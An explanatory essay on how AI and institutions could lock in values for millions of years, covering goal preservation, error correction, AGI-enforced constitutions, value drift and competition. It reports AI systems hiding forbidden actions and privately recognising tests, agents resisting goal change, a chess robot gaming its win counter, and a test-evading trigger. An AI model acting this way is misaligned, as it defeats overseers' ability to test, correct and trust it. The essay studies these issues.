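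## How values could be kept unchanged for millions of years

An AGI system able to rewrite its own goals would usually have a reason not to. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would protect its goals, because it would judge a proposed change by the goals it already has. Suppose an agent loves books, and a random fault or an arsonist's suggestion would give it the goal of burning them. Its later self might be content, but the agent would guard against the change because it still loves books and foresees that they would be burnt.

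Even a slight change to an agent's goals would affect everything it did afterwards. Omohundro therefore expects such agents to study themselves carefully before any upgrade and to state their goals explicitly, so that later versions can preserve them.

He allows three exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to itself, such as maximising the time for which its own stored goal is set to zero, but he thinks few people would design such an agent. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. And an agent facing threats might give itself a desire for revenge, even at its own expense, and show this to its opponents to deter them. A singleton would have no rivals to deter, so the last exception matters mainly in a world with several powers.

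Human rulers have a similar motive, although many people also want their values to improve. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill points out that holding on to power helps people promote almost anything they value. Liberals and fascists, for example, each risk losing power to the other if they leave the future open. But rulers have wanted permanence for thousands of years without achieving it, so the motive matters only if technology makes permanence possible.

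### Storing minds instead of texts

Writing lets people pass on rules for centuries, but readers can't ask a text how its rules apply to new situations. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the Bible. The people who wrote it have influenced the modern world more than people who lived before writing, but they didn't record enough of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise. A rule such as "preserve democracy" could have the same problem. For instance, it doesn't specify whether someone who makes a thousand digital copies of themselves gets one vote or a thousand.

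A stored emulation of a founder's brain could answer questions about how to interpret the founders' principles. Whole-brain emulation would reproduce a brain in software closely enough for the copy to think as the original did, but nobody has yet achieved it for humans. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to come first, and suggest that an AGI could answer these questions if it spent long enough asking the founders about unusual cases. It could also keep a large amount of data about the founders and use it to predict their views on cases they never discussed. The goal could be simple, like a ban on certain weapons, or open-ended, like doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

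Brain emulations would have drawbacks as guardians of a constitution. Human values change for reasons that may be unrelated to the founders' purpose, such as social pressure. Many human goals also refer to the person who has them, so two copies of an ambitious politician might each want to be president. Finnveden and colleagues think designing a new mind would give the founders more control.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that religions and political institutions can survive for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions word for word. It adds that AI might let people copy a whole regime in the same way, including the officials who interpret its laws and the police who enforce them.

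### Correcting errors

A mind in software is a long string of ones and zeros, or bits, and hardware faults occasionally flip one. The simplest defence is to keep several copies and compare them regularly, resetting each bit to the value that most copies have. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping each year, and a majority vote corrects errors yearly. An unprotected bit would flip about 1,000 times in a million years. With three copies, the vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two flip in the same year. There are three pairs, so the chance each year is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or three in a million.

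| Copies | Flips needed for the vote to fail | Chance of failure per year | Expected failures per bit in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.00004 |

A constitution of 20,000 words takes up about a million bits. With seven copies, about 35 of those bits would be wrong after a million years, causing a few dozen misprints. A mind that took up 10¹⁵ bits would have about 35 billion wrong bits, which might change how it thought. With seventeen copies, the expected number of errors in the whole mind would fall to about 0.02. Checking more often would also help. With three copies, voting every month instead of every year would cut the expected failures per bit over the same period from 3 to about 0.25.

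Engineers can improve on plain repetition with codes that spread each piece of information over many bits. According to the noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, such codes can make the chance of error in a long message arbitrarily small. Finnveden and colleagues note that this takes only a small constant multiple of the original storage.

A working mind also has to compute, and an error in one step can spoil every later step. The system can again use repetition, performing each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. The chance of a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, so the repetitions per step need to grow only in proportion to log(w) to keep a calculation of w steps equally reliable as w grows. The total work is on the order of w log w, a result that Finnveden and colleagues credit to John von Neumann and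 Nicholas Pippenger. A calculation of 10³⁰ steps would need only about twice as many repetitions per step as one of 10¹⁵.

These methods work only if information is stored in discrete units, such as ones and zeros, so that a damaged unit can be restored to its correct state. This requirement is easy to meet because nearly all current AI already stores information this way, and digital computers can simulate continuous processes as precisely as necessary.

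A more serious assumption is that the copies fail independently. If one fault flips the same bit in every copy, the copies still agree, so the vote doesn't correct the error. Suppose this happens once every 100,000 years, perhaps because of a mistake in the program that counts the votes. The bit would then go wrong about ten times in a million years, however many copies there were.

Distant backups protect against local accidents, such as the meteor strike on a single computer that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Large accidents are also easier to notice than a single wrong bit, since somebody sees the earthquake or the machine stops working. But distance doesn't protect against a software flaw that all the copies share, an intruder who can reach every site, or a ruler who orders a change to all of them. Running the copies on different hardware, with separately written software, would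 help with the shared flaw but not with the ruler.

Error correction could be used to prevent social change as well as hardware faults. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, imagines digital people living in a virtual world that resets if any key feature changes. If the inhabitants overthrew their government, the computer could restore the old one. Karnofsky finds this possibility frightening. The computer would treat any departure from the stored version as an error, even a reform that every inhabitant wanted.

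### Asking the original

An AGI that governs for centuries has to learn, and its values might change as it does. But the institution could reload the founders' original AGI from storage and consult it. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

The restored AGI would know nothing about events since its storage. Before it could settle a dispute between two colonies in the year 400,000, someone would have to explain who lived there and what each side wanted, and whoever wrote the explanation could influence the verdict. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest loading many copies, giving them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and letting them compare their conclusions. Some copies could also advise on how to brief the others. They think this would make the verdict much less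 arbitrary, though some arbitrariness might remain.

After each case, the institution could discard the experienced copies and start again from the stored original. Doing this to human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that doing it to AI systems might also be wrong. They discuss the method partly because unscrupulous rulers might use it anyway.

### Immortal rulers and designed successors

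A regime could also keep its founders in power indefinitely. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have copied his mind into a computer or trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

The copies might be less united than this suggests. Stalin wanted power for himself, so each copy might want to be the one in charge. Finnveden and colleagues' worry about self-regarding goals in brain emulations applies here too. The regime would be more secure if the copies all wanted communism to survive and didn't care which of them ruled.

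Ending ageing would also do more to preserve rulers than their values, since a dictator who lived for 10,000 years would have plenty of time to change their mind. But rulers might face less pressure for change from the people they govern. Karnofsky points out that a highly productive society without ageing could quickly reach the largest population its territory could support. New generations would then no longer replace old ones, removing what he considers a major source of change so far.

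If people still died, the living could choose the values of those who came next. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences, and he thinks people could eventually choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were designed to support the regime would not need to watch them. MacAskill therefore thinks a permanent dictatorship might look very different from the usual fictional dystopia, where much of the population secretly hates the government.

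A society's values could become fixed even without a dictator if people design their successors to share them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work similarly. If so, well-meaning parents and AI developers could end moral progress by making the next generation share their moral views.

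How long those views lasted would depend on what each generation copied. At 25 years per generation, a million years contains 40,000 handovers. If each generation modelled the next on itself, the chance of a lasting change at each handover would have to be below about 1 in 380,000 for the original values to have a 90 percent chance of surviving. If each generation instead worked from a stored original, a mistake could be corrected at the next handover, as long as the generation with the mistaken values still chose to use the original.

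### Deliberate self-modification

MacAskill also expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, and that this will be easiest for people who exist as software. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to all future evidence. A political extremist could prove their loyalty by adopting a permanent preference for their party. Ordinary people might also face social pressure to make themselves incapable of accepting views their community finds abhorrent.

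Some of these choices would leave people unwilling to reverse them. Suppose a woman gives herself the desire to obey a religious teacher, along with a desire to keep it. She could still have the technology to reverse the change, but she would have Omohundro's reason not to use it. If people like this held power for a very long time, their early choices about what to become could have lasting effects on everyone else.

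The same technology would make it easier to abandon old values, so a regime might try to forbid its use. Omohundro doubts that this would work on a capable AI whose goals favoured modifying itself. Even if its designers made it feel sick at the thought of changing its code, it might build another agent to do the forbidden computation. A regime that wanted stable AI systems would do better to give them goals they had reason to keep than to rely on preventing them from changing themselves.

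### An AGI-enforced constitution

The world government example draws on MacAskill's AGI-enforced constitution, which combines several of these mechanisms. The AGI could govern directly, or the founders could build all military and police robots to obey the constitution, prevent anyone from building disloyal robots, and consult the AGI when there is a dispute.

Stored copies of the AGI protect it from accidents, and a freshly loaded copy of the original can check the working systems. Between these checks, AI systems could test and supervise one another.

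The stored mind would need the army to enforce its interpretation of the constitution, and without that interpretation the army might split over what the constitution meant. MacAskill adds that one country could set up such a system before anyone dominated the world. The system could then shape the far future if that country later became dominant or kept a stable share of global power.

Copying the first AGI and checking the copies against it would also preserve any mistake its makers had made. Omohundro gives the example of a robot that is meant to play chess but whose goal is to increase the number in the register that counts its wins. It can stop playing and raise the number directly. Restoring the original robot would restore the same goal.

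### Giving AI the intended values

To give the first AGI the goals they intend, the founders would have to solve the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it and that there are many arguments that it could be very difficult. But they think lock-in requires only an easier version. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, so the founders wouldn't need to control systems far more intelligent than themselves. A dominant institution could also ban competing systems, so it could use slow, expensive designs and study how they worked for as long as it liked.

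The AGI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly. Founders who expected their descendants to drift from their ideals might prefer an AGI that mostly shared those ideals and never had to hand over power. Similarly, an AGI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge a few borderline cases, as long as it stopped every serious violation and rarely interfered with ordinary life.

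An institution is free to go slowly only if it is already dominant. A country that became dominant through a small lead in AI would have developed its systems during a race, and some of them might be far more capable than humans. The country could replace them with safer ones only if it could still control them.

Finnveden and colleagues think that if AGI is in wide use before anyone solves the alignment problem, there may be no time to solve it afterwards, and misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world. Those systems would have their own reasons to protect their goals, so a failure of alignment could lead to a lock-in that no human wanted.

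Work on current AI gives little reason to think developers can already solve even the easier version. One way to check an AI's goals would be to understand fully how it works. For years this was the main aim of the interpretability team at Anthropic, a leading AI company. The team tried to break neural networks, the programs behind current AI, into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

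The change is partly a response to immediate problems. Lindsey notes that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

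Some newer tools are meant to explain AI systems only partially. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. One describes a pattern of activity inside an AI system in ordinary words, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from that description alone. A good reconstruction suggests that the description contains much of the information in the original pattern.

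In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The founders of a lasting institution would need to detect such cases, because an AGI that recognised a test might behave well only until the test ended. However, the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

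*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) offers a case for optimism about full explanation, arguing that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 percent were. Cammarata presents the claim as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers who knew what each neuron does would still have to work out which goals the whole system would pursue if it governed a planet.

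Finnveden and colleagues' claim is about what a determined institution could do with AGI and plenty of time, so these difficulties with current systems don't refute it. They suggest, for example, that many copies of an AGI could examine a large network piece by piece, a task that would take humans far too long.

The founders would also face some of the risk only once, when they gave the first AGI its goals. If they had a 90 percent chance of getting those goals right, that chance wouldn't fall each year, unlike a single copy's chance of staying intact. But some mistakes show up only in unusual situations. A situation that occurs on average once in 10,000 years would have only about a 1 percent chance of arising during a century of testing. Over a million years it would arise about a hundred times, and identical copies could all make the same mistake.

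## How values could drift despite perfect copying

Error correction can keep a stored mind intact for a million years, but *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that it does not prevent unexpected changes that come from running a program correctly on new information. A governing AGI has to learn about new places, people and technologies, and what it learns changes it and can change its values.

Suppose seventeen copies of a ruling AGI spend a century dealing with a rebellious colony, and all of them come to care less about the colonists, even though no hardware has failed. A vote among the copies would not correct this change because they would all agree.

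### Goals spread through a mind

The danger would be small if an AGI stored its goals in a file separate from its knowledge. Learning would then change the knowledge but not the goals, and the institution would only have to protect the file. Decision theory usually describes agents this way, separating their beliefs from their utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

Humans don't seem to work like this. Finnveden and colleagues note that our values appear to combine many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and that experience changes these same things. A judge who has heard ten thousand fraud cases may get better at spotting liars and less inclined to pity anyone. It might be impossible to reverse the second change without losing the first.

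*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no utility function could capture such values, because organisms tell good from bad using many mechanisms that evolved at different times, respond to different situations, and work mostly implicitly. If so, founders could not write their whole outlook into a file for an AGI to adopt, though they might still be able to specify a ban on certain weapons.

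An AGI could avoid some of the causes of human drift. Finnveden and colleagues list hunger and other physical conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. They suggest that people change in these ways at least partly because changing helped their ancestors survive. Designers who understood how training shapes an AGI's goals could remove or weaken such tendencies. But an AGI that governs would still need new information, so it could not avoid that cause of drift.

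### Concepts that change meaning

A goal can also lose its meaning when an agent learns that the world is not made of the things the goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. In one example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description.

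De Blanc proposes a partial solution and tests it on a simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. The method matches each location in the new model to one or more locations in the old one, with probabilities chosen so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The agent then values a new location at the average value of the old locations it matches:

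value of new location = sum of (probability of each match × value of that old location).

The new right-hand end matches the old one almost perfectly, so the agent still goes there. But the new middle location matches the old second and third locations with about 50 percent probability each. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, it would now value the middle about half as much as its original target, and nothing in the original goal determines whether that is right.

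De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it would take too much computation for large ones. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, because those stay the same when its theories change. But the agent might then manipulate its inputs instead of improving the world.

The same problem could arise with words in a constitution such as "person", "death" and "consent". An institution might not notice if "consent" gradually came to cover agreements that the founders would have called coercion, though it would probably notice if physicists stopped believing in atoms.

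### Repeated upgrades

Each time an AGI upgrades itself, it takes a small risk of corrupting its goals. If that risk is one in a billion and independent for each upgrade, the goals have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a billion upgrades. For a 99 percent chance, the risk per upgrade would have to be about one in 100 billion. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concludes that an AI has to prove each change correct before making it. Such proofs might remove the independent risk from each upgrade, but a mistake in the method of proof could affect them all.

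Tomasik doubts that such proofs will be possible, because AGI seems most likely to come from learning systems that are messy and hard to interpret. He also suspects that a system that is easy to prove things about may be less able to learn without limit. And the old version may not understand a more intelligent new version well enough to judge it.

An institution without rivals could upgrade less often. With a one-in-a-million risk per upgrade, its goals would have a 99.9 percent chance of surviving a thousand upgrades. At technological maturity, it might have no reason to upgrade further. The billion-upgrade calculation is therefore more worrying for systems that keep rewriting themselves than for an institution that values stability above speed.

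### A society without a single goal

Tomasik also thinks that AGI may be more like a society than a single mind, with many parts that pursue their own aims and no overall utility function. Imagine that one AI system sets mining quotas, another inspects the mines and a third handles complaints. If the first becomes much faster while the others stay the same, dangerous mines may open before anyone inspects them. The government now acts as if it cares more about ore than about safety, although none of the three systems has changed its goal. Resetting each one to its original state would restore the goals but might not restore the balance between them. (Competition between groups with different values can cause a similar shift, called influence drift.)

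One remedy Tomasik considers is for a world government to install one precise utility function in every agent. Totalitarian states have tried something similar, with moderate but brief success. He thinks this would be easier with digital minds, because rulers could edit out rebellious impulses and run programs to detect rebellion. But the rulers would first have to write down a utility function that captured what they wanted, which may be impossible for values as complicated as most people's.

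### Arguments that fool every copy

Comparing copies doesn't reveal a flaw in reasoning that they all share. Suppose the constitution requires the AGI to prevent suffering, and after 200,000 years one of its systems produces an argument that a certain kind of mind cannot suffer. The institution starts using these minds for painful work. The argument is wrong, but the original AGI would make the same mistake, so a fresh copy from storage accepts the argument too.

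In a sense, the AGI's values haven't changed, since it still wants to prevent suffering. But it now causes the suffering that its founders wanted to prevent, and a million more copies would not make it more likely to notice this. An opponent who stole a copy could make things worse by privately testing arguments on it until one persuaded it.

A sound argument could also overturn the founders' values. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, for example, if natural selection gave people a moral belief because it helped them reproduce, then its seeming obvious to them is little evidence that it is true. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think it far from obvious that AI should be aligned with human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths or sadists. An AGI might come to have the same doubts about its founders' preferences.

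### Telling drift from learning

Value drift is a change in an institution's values that its earlier self would not have endorsed. An institution can change its policies without such drift. Suppose the founders ban a chemical because they believe it poisons rivers, and later research shows that it is harmless. If the institution lifts the ban because of that research, it is doing what the founders would have wanted. It would be value drift if the institution lifted the ban because it no longer cared about rivers.

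Many cases are less clear because people don't fully know their own values. Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, a discussion with Hanson, describes values as diverse even within one person and often hard to determine. The founders may have no settled view about a new case until somebody presents it to them, and their view may then depend on how it is presented.

Endorsement can also fail over a long series of changes. Each generation might approve of the next one's values, even though the first would be horrified by the hundredth's. Comparing the latest values with the stored original would reveal this drift, but it would also flag any long series of genuine discoveries that the first generation knew too little to appreciate.

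Finnveden and colleagues propose three signs that an AI system's values may have drifted as it learned:

- **Clear contradiction.** The original stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the informed version's wishes contradict them.
- **Rejection by the original.** After hearing a short but faithful summary of what the informed version wants, or how it reasons, a less informed version is confident that it has broken a rule that was never meant to be broken.
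- **Arbitrary judgement.** The informed version's verdict depends on something that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

For example, a constitution written with villages and nations in mind might say, "Every person may leave any community." In the year 300,000, ten million people have joined their brains into a single mind. A few thousand of the original members seem to want to leave, but separating them would destroy memories that all the others now share. The AGI that interprets the constitution decides that the merged mind is one person, so the clause doesn't apply and nobody may leave.

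There is no clear contradiction, because the clause doesn't define "person". The first test would catch an interpreter that let the joined mind kidnap outsiders, but it would not catch this one.

The result of the second test depends on how the case is summarized. A fresh copy of the original AGI might object if it heard that ten million people had entered a community and that its successor was refusing to let some of them leave. It might approve if it heard that a single mind sometimes felt an urge to cut out pieces of itself, and that its successor was protecting that mind. Both summaries could accurately describe the same case. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving some AI systems the job of finding accurate summaries that would make the original object. This would help expose real betrayals, but in a strange enough case, those systems might also find an alarming description of a good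 decision.

For the third test, the institution loads 100 copies of the original. Half hear the leavers' case first, and 45 of those 50 vote to let them go. The other half hear first about the damage to everyone else, and only 10 vote to let them go, so the leavers win by 55 votes to 45. If the institution had briefed 40 copies the first way and 60 the second, the leavers would have lost by about 48 votes to 52, assuming the same voting rates. The copies would agree that the order shouldn't matter, so the test shows that their verdict is arbitrary, though not which verdict is right.

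The tests are better at detecting problems than at resolving them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that when a case causes persistent disagreement, a cautious institution could choose an option that is imperfect but clearly not catastrophic, and stop its systems from thinking about the case. For instance, it might leave the joined mind as it was and forbid anyone to create another. If all 100 copies had agreed in every order, their verdict would have passed the third test but could still have rested on a shared flaw.

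### Does everything that lasts also change?

Hanson is sceptical of lock-in partly because many things that don't die of old age change anyway. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal but often change their values greatly. Software is immortal too, but its values often change, and it "consistently rots". In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview, he explains why he expects all large programs to rot and considers whether languages and corporations have the same problem.

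The comparison with software also suggests a reply, because an exact copy of an old program, running on an exact simulation of its old computer, behaves as it always did. Programs usually decay because people keep modifying them to suit new needs and surroundings. An institution could therefore keep an unchanged original to consult, which no nation has been able to do with its founders. But Hanson's point still applies to the systems that handle everyday governing, because they have to adapt.

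Hanson also expects larger systems to have more trouble preserving their values. In *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* (Hanson, 2017), he observes that more capable systems tend to be larger and more complex, and that this makes it harder to isolate a small part that contains the values, because so many parts influence what the system does. He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who expects that owners will eventually be able to choose the values of AI systems directly, and that a machine could share its predecessor's values exactly. Hanson thinks such views come from imagining future AI as "very smart" and therefore better in every way, instead of from trends in real systems.

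Those trends are real evidence, but they all come from systems that people run. Large organisations drift partly because their staff leave and have aims of their own, and AGI could change both. Tomasik quotes a later passage in which Hanson accepts that AI designers might be able to greatly reduce internal drift by keeping values in small, protected modules. Hanson still expects competition to change which values have power. A singleton has no competitors, so his objection to it depends more on whether a capable mind can have such modules.

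Tomasik considers having a human approve every major decision, but he doubts that this would preserve human values. Voters already struggle to understand their own societies. A person might approve policies without understanding them if those policies were for a galaxy full of very fast computers with far more knowledge of science and philosophy than any human. He leans towards thinking that goal preservation is pretty hard, but allows that there may be clever solutions.

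### Containing the changes

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could stay loyal to its goals even if individual AI systems drifted. It could give less power to systems that have learned a lot and more to systems that have changed little.

The institution could reset systems with routine jobs to a tested state every day. But a scientist AI might have to spend years thinking about a problem. The institution would first find the smallest change to a trusted system that gave it the necessary skills, and test the result. Copies that had spent much less time on the problem would then supervise the scientist AI, and each new design would need their approval.

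If a central group of AI systems interpreted the constitution, supervisors also wouldn't have to compare every worker's values with the whole document. They could check separately whether a worker knew roughly what the interpreters would say and whether it was trying to act accordingly. A loyal worker facing an unfamiliar problem would then ask for guidance instead of relying on its own version of the founders' values.

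A supervisor that studied a dangerous argument might find it convincing too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could instead monitor the parts of the worker's mind that represent its goals, and raise the alarm if they changed, without seeing the argument. This would require much better tools for reading AI systems' internal activity than anyone has now, and would be hardest in a mind whose goals were not stored in any particular place.

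Testers also can't create every situation. For example, an AI system could plan to misbehave only when it saw the factors of a certain enormous number. It could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers might have no practical way of finding them, so they couldn't trigger the behaviour. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could closely supervise any system that received an input nobody had been able to test.

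They conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could effectively eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. This seems reasonable for random changes in individual systems, which supervisors and fresh copies should usually catch. It is harder to accept for errors that the supervisors would also make. The best protection against those is to avoid the thoughts that lead to them.

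### Halting philosophy or technology

An institution that feared drift enough could prevent all reasoning that might plausibly change its values. Finnveden and colleagues note that even incoherent values could last if nobody reflected on them. If the institution also stopped technological and social change, it would rarely meet a situation its founders hadn't considered, and its AI systems would have little left to learn.

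Stopping philosophy while technology advanced would be difficult, because new technology raises philosophical questions. An institution that could copy minds would have to decide whether destroying one of two copies was murder. It could train simple AI systems to recognise and block dangerous arguments, but they might miss an argument of a new kind. If one dangerous argument arose each century and the filter stopped 99.9 percent of them, one would get through about every 100,000 years.

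Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems would probably not need to be shielded from certain ideas to remain stable. If they did, the institution might also need enough surveillance to stop people from inventing or spreading those ideas.

Halting technology is a much better defence for modest goals than for ambitious ones, because it sacrifices less of what the institution values. An institution that wanted as many good lives as possible would lose almost everything by stopping before it could reach other stars. One that only wanted people to keep practising a particular religion on Earth might lose very little until the planet became uninhabitable.

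Halting philosophy would have a downside even for modest goals, because the institution could never discover that its founders had made a moral mistake. A world that had stopped moral inquiry in 1700 would probably have kept slavery. The founders might accept this risk if they were certain of their values, but they could be certain and still be badly wrong. Stagnation also wouldn't prevent every new situation, since ice ages and asteroids would still create some over a million years.

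### If reflection leads everyone to the same values

Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy far enough would end up behaving in very similar ways, whatever values they started with. This might happen if there are moral facts that careful thinkers tend to discover. It might also happen if agents expect distant strangers to reason as they do, and so cooperate by acting on a compromise between their values, even though they can never communicate.

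If so, an institution could lock in values that differed from this shared endpoint only if it refused to reflect. If draft constitutions A and B both allow open inquiry and lead to the same values after 10,000 years, a campaign that raises A's chance of adoption by one percentage point gains the equivalent of 100 years under A instead of B. But if B bans moral inquiry forever, the gain could last as long as civilisation does. The rules about inquiry would then be the most important part of a constitution.

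However, convergence is far from certain. Even if there are moral facts, an agent might discover them and not care. It might then protect its existing goals because, as Omohundro argues, it judges any change by the goals it already has. Agents could also agree that torture is wrong and still disagree about how to use a galaxy. And if the order in which agents consider arguments affects what they conclude, as it did with the joined mind, two sincere inquiries could reach different answers.

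Finnveden and colleagues also allow that most humans might, on their own, eventually reach fairly similar views about what is good, or that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goal they could never change. Either would make the future depend less on who happened to win power, even if the technology for lock-in existed.

### Goal drift in today's AI

Researchers have started to measure goal drift in language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. In some tests the goal was to cut carbon emissions, while emails and news stories pushed the models towards profit. All four drifted to some degree, apparently in large part because they imitated patterns in the preceding text. The best kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).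 Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer models hardly drifted under such pressure, but many did when they took over from an older model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This suggests that a fresh copy could drift because of what is in its predecessor's records. But these goals came from written instructions, not from training, and the simulations lasted only dozens of steps. A model that never drifted in ten runs of 30 steps could still have a 1 percent chance of drifting at each step, so these results can't be used to estimate stability over a million years.

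*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies whole populations and uses "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent. In its mathematical model, an AI learns its users' views and repeats them back, and the users mistake this for independent evidence. With 100 users, the group becomes confident of something false even if the AI and the users each give the other's views only slightly more than a tenth of the weight claimed for them. In simulations with 100 AI agents playing the users, opinions converged on extreme positions on all four topics tested. In about a year of real ChatGPT conversations, the ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages became less diverse with GPT-4 but more diverse with GPT-3.5. Diversity trends also turned downwards after some model updates, but Qiu and colleagues are not certain why. These results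 give some reason to think that people and AI systems could narrow each other's values without anyone intending it, though a year of conversations cannot show whether such a change would last even a century.

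## Competition, and lock-in without a single ruler

The values that shape a civilisation can change even if none of its members change their minds, because some groups gain power relative to others. Suppose two peoples each hold half of the settled territory in a region of space and never alter their values. One expands its territory by 0.1 percent each year by settling empty stars, while the other does not expand. After 5,000 years, the second people holds less than 1 percent of the settled territory.

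This is influence drift. The safeguards against value drift would not detect it, because a stored copy of the second people's founders would find nothing wrong with their descendants' values. A singleton could stop influence drift by force, but a world of many independent powers has nobody to do that, so it can lock in values only if something else prevents competition from determining which values survive.

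### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad. Competition alone doesn't make a future evolutionary, since a society can set up markets and elections on purpose. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count either, if the dominant powers might have agreed to it beforehand.

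Assadi's main historical case is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory with hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across the world and so nobody chose it for humanity.

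Competition might shape digital minds in the same way, but faster. If owners can copy and modify such minds freely, the ones that focus best, or most fear doing badly, will get the most work and the most copies. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete. Even if someone later stopped the competition, the minds left to choose the future would be the ones it had produced.

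Modern life seems to count against this picture, since countries keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. People are now far richer than they need to be to survive, but if a fixed stock of resources can produce only a limited amount of wealth, population growth could eventually bring them back to subsistence. Technology also changes too quickly for competition to eliminate the practices that are poorly suited to each stage.

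The second reason complicates the usual case for lock-in, because technological maturity is supposed to help make values permanent but would also give selection enough time to act on any remaining differences.

### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi thinks three conditions could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future.

- **World government.** It could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but that hardly anyone wants.
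- **Strong coordination.** Separate powers could agree to the same bans and keep to them.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** Each group could ignore its competitors because they couldn't take what it had.

A country whose growth suddenly accelerated might conquer the others and form a world government. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and Assadi suggests that a similar leap could take a country from 15 percent to perhaps 95 percent. But several countries might accelerate together, and a poor country with nuclear weapons can hold off a much richer one. The government would also have to last. If it broke up into competing states after a million years, it would have governed for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

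Assadi borrows an example of coordination without a government from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place, moved along by one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. The fishers had two advantages that a pact to limit military AI would lack. They could see who was in the wrong place, and catching more fish didn't make anyone strong enough to take over the town.

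The Andaman Islanders show how a defensive advantage can let a way of life survive without having to be competitive. Farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but for a long time they couldn't reach remote islands, and some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering. The sea gave the islanders less protection once ships improved.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability can't be lower than the probability that they are all absent:

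P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

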